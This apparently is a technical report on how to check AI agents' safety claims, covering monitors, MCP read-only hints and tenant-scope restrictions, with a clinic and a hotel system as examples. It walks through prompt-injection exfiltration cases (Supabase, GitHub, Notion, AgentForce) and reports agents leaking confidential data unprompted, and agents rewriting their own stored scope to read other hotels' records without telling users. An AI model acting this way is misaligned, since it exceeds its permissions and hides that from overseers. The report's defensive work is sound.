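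Xu also shows what a single-run monitor can achieve if it is allowed some mistakes. The limit takes the same form as the one for telling trusted text from untrusted text. If d is the total variation distance between the transcripts of clean runs and those of leaking runs, the average of the monitor's success rates on the two kinds is at most

1/2 + d/2.

A crude leak puts d close to 1. If an assistant gives "O+" as someone's delivery address, one transcript is enough to show that it took the value from somewhere else. This is compatible with the result of Pandey and colleagues, because that result concerns monitors that never raise a false alarm. In practice, single-run monitors can catch crude leaks but miss leaks that look like normal answers.

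### What existing guardrails cover

Pandey and colleagues compare six published or deployed ways of controlling an agent's actions. Their policy has five parts:

- The agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- Disclosures depend only on what the purpose permits.
- Outputs do not draw on untrusted sources in forbidden ways.
- Disclosures stay within the user's consent, both one at a time and in total.
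- The agent uses delegated authority only after a fresh check.

They divide violations of these parts into eight classes.

| Mechanism | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | Each action, compared with the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels on data, and what each result depends on | 3 |
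| CaMeL | The flow of data and control, and capabilities | 5 |
| Fides | Confidentiality and integrity labels | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |
| The auditor that Pandey and colleagues propose | Two runs with the same purpose | 8 |

All six existing mechanisms fail on the same class, the relational purpose violation. Fides and SAFEFLOW cover one of their seven classes only by also blocking some legitimate actions.

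Pandey and colleagues did not run any of the guardrails. They assumed that each one could observe as much as its published description supports. They then used a solver to search small symbolic models of an agent for violations that a monitor with that much information would miss. An exhaustive search gave the same result as the solver for all 72 combinations of class and level of observation. This makes programming errors unlikely, but it doesn't show that the models resemble a real deployment. A real guardrail could score lower because of a defect, and it could do better on the purpose class only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

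Pandey and colleagues also count it as a failure when a guardrail blocks compliant behaviour, so a guardrail that fails on the purpose class in the table does not necessarily let the leak through. Fides, for example, could block a compliant message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method of Fides. It gives a model's response the labels of everything the model has just read. If the model had just read the reasons in the calendar, and they were labelled confidential, a policy on outgoing messages would block it from offering a slot to an outsider, whether or not the reasons had influenced the offer.

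Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a limited amount from its decisions. They chose not to enforce full noninterference because it would essentially forbid calling any tool with publicly visible effects after one that may read secrets. That would rule out much of the work most agents do.

Many important guarantees do not raise this problem, and for those the choice of monitor matters a great deal. Pandey and colleagues tested a calendar agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B with a task in which each disclosure was acceptable alone but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. This is a single-run property, because a program can add up the disclosures as they happen. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

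- With no guard, the agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of the 60 runs.
- A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, a difference that could easily be chance.
- A guard that kept a running total left none, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about relational violations. It does show that a guard needs to track the quantity the guarantee limits, and that checking each action more strictly is not a substitute.

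### Judges with one run and with two

To test the relational case, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the calendar runs. Each model saw ten versions of the scenario three times each. The versions differed in their slots, hidden reasons and wording. At first the models saw one action at a time and had to allow or block it.

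Eight of the nine judges never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials with no leak, so it was probably just a little more cautious. All nine blocked an obvious attack, an instruction to forward data to an outsider, in 30 of 30 trials, so leniency alone doesn't explain the missed leaks. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time. Llama-4-Maverick detected it in only 17 of 30 trials, so a judge can miss a violation even when it has the right evidence.

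Ten variations on one story are a small sample, and repeating them only measures how consistent the judges are. Xu found the same pattern in a different setting, a service that holds data for several customers. In each test an assistant stated a personal detail, and the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to the customer who asked or to another. A coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values was the customer's own, so the monitor could not tell from the transcript. Nine mostly older models scored 50.5% on average. When told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, they scored 50.4%, and the imagined run matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When given a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0%.

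### Accepting false alarms, comparing runs or auditing offline

Pandey and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to detect relational violations has three options. (Prevention is a separate matter. If the model sees only which slots are free, its offer can't depend on the reasons, and a later section covers designs of this kind.)

The simplest option is to accept false alarms. The clinic could apply Schneider's rule about files and messages, blocking every message to an outsider once the assistant has read a record. This is sound, and it suits a task in which the assistant rarely needs to write to outsiders after reading something sensitive. It would make an assistant useless if its main job were answering patients' employers and insurers.

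A monitor could also compare runs during operation. Before the clinic's assistant replies to an employer, a second copy could handle the same request with a different diagnosis in the record, and the monitor could compare the two replies. The second copy would need tools with no real effects, so that it did not send e-mails of its own.

Some defences against prompt injection already rerun the agent in this way. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request and reruns the agent on the tool results alone. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, an instruction planted in those results probably caused them. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request but weakens any instructions in the outside text, then blocks tool calls that disappear in the second run. AttriGuard roughly doubled the amount of text the model had to process, an increase many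 operators could accept. Neither system varies the secret data, so neither checks the purpose condition. The comparison of six guardrails does not include them.

However, a difference between two runs does not always indicate wrongdoing. An agent often has good reason to act on what it reads, and such an action can also disappear when the text changes. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a matched comparison in which AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones.

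Checking for secrecy by comparing runs has a similar difficulty, because a model rarely words a reply the same way twice. The monitor has to ignore harmless differences, and whatever it ignores can contain a leak. Xu tested monitors at both extremes. Those that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark elsewhere in the reply. Those that compared everything caught 90.4% of leaks in passing remarks, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Comparison therefore works best when few parts of a reply can vary, as in a form with fixed fields.

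The remaining option is to audit the agent offline, before it goes into use or at intervals afterwards. An auditor can run the same request many times with different hidden data, which a live monitor usually can't do. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling agent. They kept the free slots fixed, alternated between two hidden reasons, and checked that the agent usually shared slots, so that refusals alone could not explain the absence of a leak.

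In their first analysis, they reported a significant leak that persisted across repetitions. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots under both reasons. The apparent leak came from a program that counted a word in the agent's phrasing. Once they compared only what the policy covers, they found no leak in 80 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence.

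Pandey and colleagues attribute this result to the model's own behaviour and warn that it may not hold if the model changes. No monitor contributed to it. A clinic relying on such an audit would have some evidence that the condition holds, but the condition would still depend on the model, so the clinic would need to repeat the audit whenever its provider replaced the model.

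## Judging a read-only permission

"Database read-only" is the most likely of the clinic's four flags to support a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. Whether the assistant changed a record is a single-run property, and ordinary software can refuse a write however the model words its request. But suppliers use "read-only" for very different arrangements, some of which don't block writes at all. A reviewer has to find out what enforces the flag before deciding what it guarantees.

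### Five arrangements with the same name

A read-only permission is weakest when it is just a label, where the supplier declares that its tool only reads and no other program checks. The tool can still write if its code contains a line that does so.

A *text filter* examines each query before it reaches the database and rejects those that contain commands such as DELETE. It can miss some changes because SQL, the language used to query most databases, has many ways to express them. For example, EXPLAIN describes how the database would carry out a query, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the query to time it, so a filter that allows everything beginning with EXPLAIN would allow a deletion. Rejecting every query that contains the word "delete" would block a harmless search for notes containing that word. In the worst-case test, the opponent writes the query, so the filter's author must have anticipated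 every wording.

A *read-only transaction* moves the check into the database engine. A transaction is a group of commands that a database treats as one unit. *SET TRANSACTION*, a manual page for the widely used database PostgreSQL, explains how a program can declare a transaction read-only. The engine then refuses commands that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, create, alter or drop anything, or change who has which rights. EXPLAIN ANALYZE also fails if the command inside it is forbidden.

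PostgreSQL's read-only transactions still allow changes to temporary tables, which disappear when the session ends. The documentation calls this a "high-level notion of read-only" that does not prevent all writes to disk. An engineer who needs the disk untouched, perhaps to preserve evidence after a break-in, can't rely on it.

A bigger problem is that the session can change its own mode. PostgreSQL transactions allow writing by default, and a read-only declaration covers only one transaction. A program can make read-only the default for a session, but any transaction can override it. Suppose a tool server opens a read-only transaction and then sends the database whatever text the model has written, even if it contains several commands. The text can end the transaction, and a deletion that follows will run in a new transaction that allows writing. The flag was accurate when the start-up program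 read it, but even the narrow guarantee that the data stays unchanged depended on what the model wrote.

A *database account without write rights* takes that choice away, because the rights belong to the account and not to the transaction. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, does this in its MCP server's read-only mode by running the model's queries as a read-only user. Such an account may still be able to write by calling a stored function that the database owner has set up to run with the owner's rights, so those functions need checking.

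Finally, a clinic could give the assistant a *replica*, a separate copy of the database on another machine. Even a successful write would alter only the copy, provided the copy has no connection back to the original. But the copy can lag behind the original, so the assistant might offer a slot that someone booked a minute ago.

| Arrangement | Who or what enforces it | Does "the data stays unchanged" depend on the model? |
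|---|---|---|
| Supplier's label | Nobody | Yes, if the tool is able to write |
| Text filter | A program that reads the query's wording | Yes, the model must not produce a wording that the filter misses |
| Read-only transaction | The database engine, for one transaction | Yes, if the model's text can end the transaction or change its mode |
| Account without write rights | The database engine, for every query from that account | No, unless the account can call a function with greater rights |
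| Replica | The separation between two machines | No, if nothing on the copy can reach the original |

The name of a flag also rarely shows how much it restricts. According to an earlier description, preserved in a Supabase code change, Supabase's read-only flag applied only to the database tools and not to others such as `create_project`, so an agent in "read-only" mode could still create a new project in the customer's account. The current version disables those other tools as well, including the ones that delete a database branch or pause a project. Two customers with the same setting could therefore have had different protection if they ran different versions of the server.

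Google's coding tool Antigravity had a restriction with a similar hole. By default, its file-reading tools refused to open files that a project had listed as private. Willison (2025) describes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor in which the model, after this refusal, switched to the tool for running commands, which worked at a lower level, and read the file. This was possible because the restriction was built into particular tools and not into the operating system underneath them.

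### The MCP hints as labels

MCP tool hints belong in the top row of the table. The protocol added them in March 2025, and each has a default that applies when a tool's supplier omits it.

| Hint | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
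| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same inputs | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | True |

These cautious defaults cannot protect against a supplier who gives a false answer, and the protocol's designers worried about this from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post recounts that the designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

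Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, repeats the specification's rule that clients should not act on hints from untrusted servers. The March post reports that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. If so, an employee who installs a server just to try it out has also unintentionally accepted its hints as true.

A client can let a risky tool call through even when the tool's hints are true. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses hints to decide whether a tool needs approval. Codex CLI checks `readOnlyHint` first, and a tool with the value true may run without approval. It considers `openWorldHint` only for tools that are neither read-only nor destructive. Both hints might be true of a web-fetch tool, which modifies nothing but contacts outside systems.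 The read-only hint is enough to let that tool run, even though the model can put a patient's record into the address the tool fetches.

In the March post, the maintainers ask anyone who proposes a new field of this kind, "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a field is useful only when it is true, it is a contract, and the maintainers want something other than the annotation to enforce it, such as the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. They also say that anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft should use network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs).

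By this standard, a safety certificate always needs a contract, because its claim fails if the condition is false. A certificate can still mention `readOnlyHint`, but only alongside evidence from one of the lower rows of the first table. According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations, six proposals for changing them are open, and the group is considering whether some values should come from a runtime check instead of a fixed declaration. A runtime value would be more current, but someone would still have to enforce it.

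### Data that leaves through a read-only connection

Suppose the enforcement is perfect, and no query from the assistant can alter the clinic's database. This is worth having because a confused model cannot delete a patient's allergy record, and an attacker cannot make the assistant copy one patient's details into a field that another patient can see. The clinic doesn't need to assume anything about the model's behavior to say that the assistant has left the database unchanged.

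However, reading puts a copy of the data into the model's working text, where the database can't control it, and the model's answer can leak it. In an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce, which Willison also describes, an outsider submitted instructions through a web form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent looked up other customers' e-mail addresses and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. Displaying the answer sent the addresses to whoever owned the image's domain. Salesforce allowed images only from listed sites, but the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers had bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted sites.

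The address of a web request can carry data in the same way without the user seeing anything. Abi Raghuram showed this in September 2025 with the agent in Notion, a program for shared documents. A PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background for the agent to collect the names of a company's clients and the revenue from each, put them in a web address, and pass that address to the search tool. A search tool modifies nothing, and neither the PDF nor the client list changed.

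Such leaks don't require an attacker. Gurung and Pardinas (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, tested research agents on questions that could be answered only by combining private documents with public web pages, and found that the agents frequently leaked private information in their outside queries. The clinic's assistant could do the same while trying to help. If it looked for advice on preparing for a particular scan while taking a particular medicine, whoever received the request would learn about both the scan and the medicine.

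The remaining way out is another server's write tool, such as the clinic's e-mail tool, on which the database's flag places no limit.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an outsider could steal data through an agent. The attack requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the attack fails, however easily the model can be tricked. Willison thinks removing one is the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

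A session has the trifecta if its tools together bring private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel. The model's answer also counts as an outgoing channel if an outsider receives it or if displaying it causes a web request.

An e-mail search tool, for example, gives a model both private data and untrusted content, since a mailbox holds confidential messages and messages from strangers. A web-fetch tool brings in untrusted content and provides a way to send data out. Neither tool alone completes the trifecta, but the two together do. Both suppliers could honestly set `readOnlyHint` to true, so a session with only read-only tools can still expose data to theft.

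The risk thus depends on all the tools in a session, so a user who adds a server can complete the trifecta without changing any value on the existing tools. A program also can't compute the union from today's MCP hints, because no hint records whether a tool reads private data. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations that would help fill this gap.

The trifecta test covers only theft through a planted instruction, so a session without untrusted content passes even if the model might publish private data by mistake. Passing rules out that kind of attack but does not prove that data will not reach the wrong people.

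### The Supabase and GitHub demonstrations

In mid-2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a developer using the code editor Cursor with Supabase's MCP server. In the demonstration, a fictional company kept support tickets and secret access tokens in the same database. An attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for Cursor's agent. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions, fetched the table of tokens, and posted its contents in the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

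The database in this setup had row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, but the agent connected with an account exempt from those limits, so the feature did not restrict what it could read. A flag showing that row-level security was on would still have been accurate, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that the protection stayed in force throughout. Read-only mode was off, since the agent wrote the stolen data back into the ticket.

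Read-only mode would have stopped this attack by blocking that message. As Willison notes, it prevents the agent from sending data out through the database. But the agent would still have read the tokens, and might have leaked them through any other tool in the session that could send text. Supabase concedes this, and names prompt injection as its leading concern "even in read-only mode".

Supabase at first responded by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and by testing this on weaker models. It later wrote that such measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice became to keep agents away from live data and connect them to development databases or anonymised copies instead. An exact copy protects the original from changes but exposes the same information to a thief, so anonymising it reduces what can be stolen. As of September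 2025, Supabase knew of no customer whose data had leaked in this way.

The company now hosts the server itself. As of mid-2026 it recommends read-only mode in its instructions, but a customer still has to request it by adding `read_only=true` to the server's address. Supabase also documents a setting that restricts the server to a single project and another that switches off groups of tools. A reviewer who hears that a system "uses Supabase's read-only server" should ask to see the address.

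The GitHub demonstration of May 2025 had the same structure. Someone planted instructions in an issue, a public discussion thread attached to a software project. When a user asked an agent to look through the project's issues, the agent followed the instructions, read the user's private projects, and published details from them in the public one. GitHub correctly labeled the private projects as private throughout. A single server had given the agent all three parts of the trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out), as Supabase's server did later.

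GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from publishing through that server. About 17% of users turn it on, according to the March 2026 post on annotations, so most people run the server with its write tools available.

### Disclosure with no attacker

Both demonstrations needed someone to plant an instruction, but in September 2026 the security company Glow reported a leak that nobody had instigated. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images, from developers at over 300 organisations, that coding agents had published on GitHub. The images included customers' billing records and an internal payments console.

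Heaton (2026) explains the cause in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Developers often ask an agent to attach before-and-after screenshots to a proposed code change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to such a proposal but not pictures. People got round this by dragging the image into a browser window, which an agent working from a command line can't do, so the agents created new public projects, put the screenshots there, and linked to them from the private proposal. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, and the agent gave the same explanation in its recorded reasoning.

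The companies' private projects stayed private, and monitoring only those projects would have shown an ordinary link. In 93% of cases the public copy was under an employee's personal username, where checks on the company's own account would not have found it. Common scanning tools also missed the leak because they look for secrets in text, not in images. Glow sells security software and stands to benefit from alarming figures, but its main evidence is images that anyone could have opened.

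In a November 2026 simulation, the data-security company Cyberhaven asked agents running on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. It gave them internal documents that included confidential board papers and customer data. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Agents running on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 57 of 60 runs, and those running on the other two models did so in 30 of 40.

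The documents were marked confidential, and the agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway. In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, the agents exposed whole confidential files. In others, they included the information in newly written text, which a control that looks for known files would miss. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never raised the relevant material with the simulated user.

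Cyberhaven sells protection against this failure. Cyberhaven (2026) announced Agentic Data Security on 5 November, the same month as the reports of the test, but did not include the product in the test. The test also used only one simulated company and one task, which required the agent to publish something. Automated assessment classified most of the runs. People reviewed 29 runs, confirmed a disclosure in all of them, and agreed with the exact automated classification in 26. The result is good evidence that capable agents can leak without an attacker, but not of how often a clinic's assistant would.

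Researchers without a product to sell have studied the same problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested agents on 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. They checked, among other things, whether an agent recognises sensitive data, considers who will receive it, and takes no more than the task needs. In CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks from Wenjie Fu and colleagues, the rate of privacy violations reached 51%, according to LeadDev. Much of the difference between 51% and 87% probably comes from the choice of tasks, and neither number transfers to another system.

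These disclosures needed only permission to read one thing and permission to send another, and that finding does transfer. If the company had set a read-only flag on the source documents, the flag would have been true in all 87 of Cyberhaven's disclosures, because copying a document into a report does not alter it.

### The clinic's database flag

A reviewer can check the clinic's flag in four steps.

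1. **Find the enforcer on the live connection.** The clinic uses an account without write rights, so the database engine enforces the flag. An engineer should confirm this with the account that the assistant actually uses, by attempting a harmless write and seeing the engine refuse it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* shows how a check can go astray. Part of Supabase's software read a data-sharing setting from one organisation and then opened a project to an AI tool without checking that the project belonged to that organisation.
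2. **List the functions that the account can call.** Suppose the clinic's database has one that stamps each record with the time somebody last viewed it, and that it runs with the owner's rights. Reading a record then changes it. The change is harmless, but "no record changes" is now false, and the clinic has to name the fields it means.
3. **Write down the sentence that the flag supports.** Here it is "nothing the assistant sends through its database account changes an appointment or a clinical entry". This holds whatever the model does. It doesn't cover a receptionist who edits a record because the assistant's note told her to.
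4. **List what else is in the session.** The clinic's session has the full trifecta, with four routes out: the e-mail tool, the web-fetch tool, the translation service and the replies.

The clinic can include the sentence from step 3 in its safety case without assuming anything about the model. The read-only flag does not support the clinic's claim that record text reaches only the patient, the staff and the model provider, and moving the assistant to a replica would not change that.

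## Judging a restricted scope

The clinic's scope flag is true when the database returns records from only one clinic. Unlike the read-only flag, it limits what the model can read, so it could protect patients' privacy as well as the records. How much it protects them depends on whether the limit matches the assistant's task or only the permissions of the account it uses.

### What a credential allows and what a task needs

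A *credential* is a password, key or signed token that a program presents to prove its rights, and its scope is everything those rights cover. A task usually needs much less. A regional manager may have the right to see every clinic in the group, but confirming one patient's appointment requires only one record from one clinic. An *entitlement check* compares a request with the credential, so it can confirm that the account had the right to make the request but not that the task required it.

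Accounts and programs commonly have more rights than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excess rights. These extra rights persist because people and ordinary programs rarely use them. Agents are less predictable. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have done the job.

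*SkillScope* (2026) defines an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or the task doesn't need it. The same action under the same credential can therefore be proper in one session and improper in another, and a fixed list of permissions cannot express that difference.

Many web services use the OAuth standard to let one program act for a user at another service. An OAuth scope can permit an agent to make transfers, but according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026) it cannot limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. A proposed extension can carry amounts and names, but each call then needs its own scope, so the user has to confirm every step. In the design in *Beyond OAuth*, a model instead translates ordinary language into a fixed grammar once, in advance, and deterministic software does the later checks.

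That design still relies on a model to define the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this definition can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) assigns the decision to the software that launches the agent and issues its credentials, because an agent cannot be trusted to narrow its own rights. A reviewer who sees a flag such as "limited to the current task" should find out what sets the task's limits.

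### The Stochastic Deputy experiment

Baig and colleagues used hotel management software to test what happens when a credential covers more than the task. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the software. Many hotels share one database, and each is a *tenant*, a customer whose data the system must keep separate from the others'. In the usual design, the calling program names a tenant, and the service returns that tenant's records if the caller is entitled to them. This works for an ordinary program because its code determines which tenant it names. In an agent, the model chooses the tenant, and a guest's message or a supplier's document can influence that choice.

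The researchers call a deputy *stochastic* when it meets three conditions:

- It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which to use.
- Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so identical inputs may lead to different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the user.

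Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, met the first condition but not the second.

Let E(p) be the set of tenants that account p is entitled to, and Rows(t) the records of tenant t. If an attacker gains control of the model's choices, the records within reach are

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

This is no more than the task already covered for someone who runs a single hotel, but for someone who manages a portfolio it includes every hotel in it.

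In the experiment, each agent worked at one hotel with an account that was entitled to three. The tool server held the only database credentials, and the researchers compared three arms:

- With a *tenant parameter*, the model called `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server accepted any of the three hotels.
- With a *parameter and a prompt rule*, the tool was the same, but a standing instruction told the model never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text asking it to.
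- With *no parameter*, the model called `get_reservations(limit)`, and the session supplied the hotel.

The control trials contained only a harmless request. In others, the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. The remaining trials used blatant injections, either a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. The researchers used the server's log, rather than the agent's own account, to identify leaks, and counted a trial as a leak if any tool result contained a record from another hotel.

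They ran 373 trials on eight model configurations from five providers. The table shows how many trials leaked out of the total, excluding the harmless controls, none of which leaked.

| Models | Plausible request, tenant parameter | Plausible request, parameter and prompt rule | Plausible request, no parameter | Blatant injection, tenant parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 26 |
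| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 13 | 18 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 11 of 13 | 27 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 30 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 12 of 56 | 46 of 132 |

### What the entitlement check missed

With the tenant parameter, models tried to read another hotel's records in 26 of the 41 trials that used a plausible request, and the server returned the records all 26 times. The entitlement check was correct and passed. Several agents raised a concern about authorisation but supplied the figures anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance in the same answer that contained the data.

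The server could not distinguish a manager's comparison of the three hotels from an attacker's, because both produce the same call and pass the same entitlement check. Baig and colleagues therefore treat this as a question of authority, which a better detector of suspicious text could not settle. A sceptic could say that nothing leaked, since the account was entitled to all three hotels and a manager might well want to compare them. But if the safety case states that the session concerns one hotel, something other than the entitlement check has to enforce that limit.

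With the prompt rule, none of the 33 trials leaked. Claude had leaked in all 18 of its trials without the rule and leaked in none with it, so the rule clearly changed its behaviour. The GPT-5.6 models had already refused without the rule, so their 15 trials are weak evidence of its effect. The researchers did not try the rule on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini, which had followed blatant injections most often. Zero leaks in 33 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

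Prompt rules did worse in a test of MCP tools cited in *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted them. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4% and 37%. The rate was zero when a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list the model received.

### Removing the choice

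When the tool had no tenant parameter, it leaked nothing in any of the 56 trials, because the model could not name another hotel in a valid call. Twenty-four agents visibly tried to reach another hotel. The number that would have tried may be higher, since agents that connected through MCP could not make a well-formed request for the server to log.

Twelve agents still got another hotel's records by changing their own stored scope, which the test set-up had left writable. Eleven of them ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini, and none disclosed this in its answer to the user. Fandaqah's live system instead carries the scope in a signed token, which an agent can't rewrite without the signing key. The live server refused all seven kinds of missing, forged or altered credential that the researchers tried. They conclude that removing the parameter and protecting the scope are both necessary. Anyone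 who relies on a scope flag therefore needs to know where the system stores the scope and whether anything the agent can run can change it.

All twelve had access to a *shell*, a program for running commands on the computer, and the agents without one had stayed within their scope. The researchers first suspected that the shell explained the difference, but the agents without one ran on the two smallest models, so the model could also have explained it. To test this, they ran Claude with no tenant parameter, once with only the hotel tools and once with a shell and file access as well. Claude leaked in 0 of 15 trials in each setup.

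This comparison shows that shell access is not enough to make an agent exceed its scope. But Claude never altered its scope in any condition, so the result doesn't establish that shells are harmless. A paired test on Gemini would have been more informative. An agent that cannot write to its scope record cannot alter it, whatever model it runs on, and an operator can control write access more easily than how a model tends to behave.

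The models differed in which planted instructions they followed. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini each obeyed the fake system directive in all 18 trials, while Claude and the GPT-5.6 models never did. Gemini also followed the hidden guest note in 9 of 18 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini in none. A company that moved from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6 would have gone from frequent leaks to none without changing its own code, and another model update could reverse that.

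Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that tested blatant injections with either the prompt rule in place or the parameter removed. All 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had refused the same injections even when the tool would have carried them out, so the result adds almost nothing to the case for either design. The case for removing the parameter rests on the tool's definition, which an engineer can read.

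### From one tenant to the right tenant

The design that Baig and colleagues propose does not fully solve the problem that their experiment demonstrates. It aims for what they call *scope confinement*, meaning that every record returned belongs to a tenant (here, a hotel) that the account may see. In the experiment, the session limited the agent to one hotel. In the proposed design, the token carries the account's full entitlement, and when a tool has to work on a single hotel, the agent selects it from those the account may see. An opponent in the model's place could select the wrong one. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their design confines reads to the credential's entitlement, not to the tenant meant for a particular session. A reviewer can close the gap by requiring ordinary software to issue a credential for only one tenant when the session starts.

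A limit on one table may not extend to the tables connected to it. A query that returns only one hotel's reservations can still attach guest details that belong to another hotel, because a shared register links bookings to people who have stayed at both. In Fandaqah's database, about two-fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. The proposed design adds the tenant condition to every connected table.

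The restriction is more reliable when the database engine applies the condition, because a query that bypasses the approved path then fails. If an application module applies it instead, the database account can still read everything, and code that bypasses the module exposes every tenant's data. Fandaqah's live system uses the application module because changing the production database required separate approval. The researchers saw the engine reject such queries only on a local copy.

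Enforcement can be slow when an account covers several tenants. The obvious ways to check whether a record belongs to a set of tenants make the database scan the whole index instead of going straight to the right entries. One such query took 5,781 milliseconds, while a version that joined the table to a short list of permitted tenants took 101. The faster version needs an index on the tenant column, and roughly a fifth of the tables that the tools could use lacked one.

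The live system used neither version. Its query took 452 milliseconds for three tenants, against 65 milliseconds with the tenant filter alone. Most of the difference came from a missing index for the condition that hides deleted records, but the researchers could not install the index to confirm that it would help. Between 10 and 15 tenants, the database switched to a different search plan, and the query time rose from about one second to ten. The version suited to enforcement by the database engine took about 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants, so the stronger arrangement was also faster in this case.

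Opening a new connection for every request added another 638 milliseconds, although the measurement ran over a private network link that probably inflated it. The system opens new connections because a reused one may still carry the previous user's scope. If an engineer later reuses connections to save time, one customer could read another's data even though every query is correct, and the log would show nothing unusual.

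All these figures come from one company's database, and the researchers expect the mechanisms, but not the numbers, to carry over to other systems. They offer an argument from stated assumptions, not a machine-checked proof. They tested one real account against the live data and found no record outside its entitlement. Their test of the live server's credentials covered only refusals, so it did not show that the server correctly accepts a valid token. They also assume that administrators grant the right entitlements, since a correct system will still return whatever records a mistaken grant allows.

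### Tests that were not isolated

Scope can also mean the systems that an agent may reach over a network. In two sets of incidents in 2026, agents reached real systems from tests that their operators believed were isolated.

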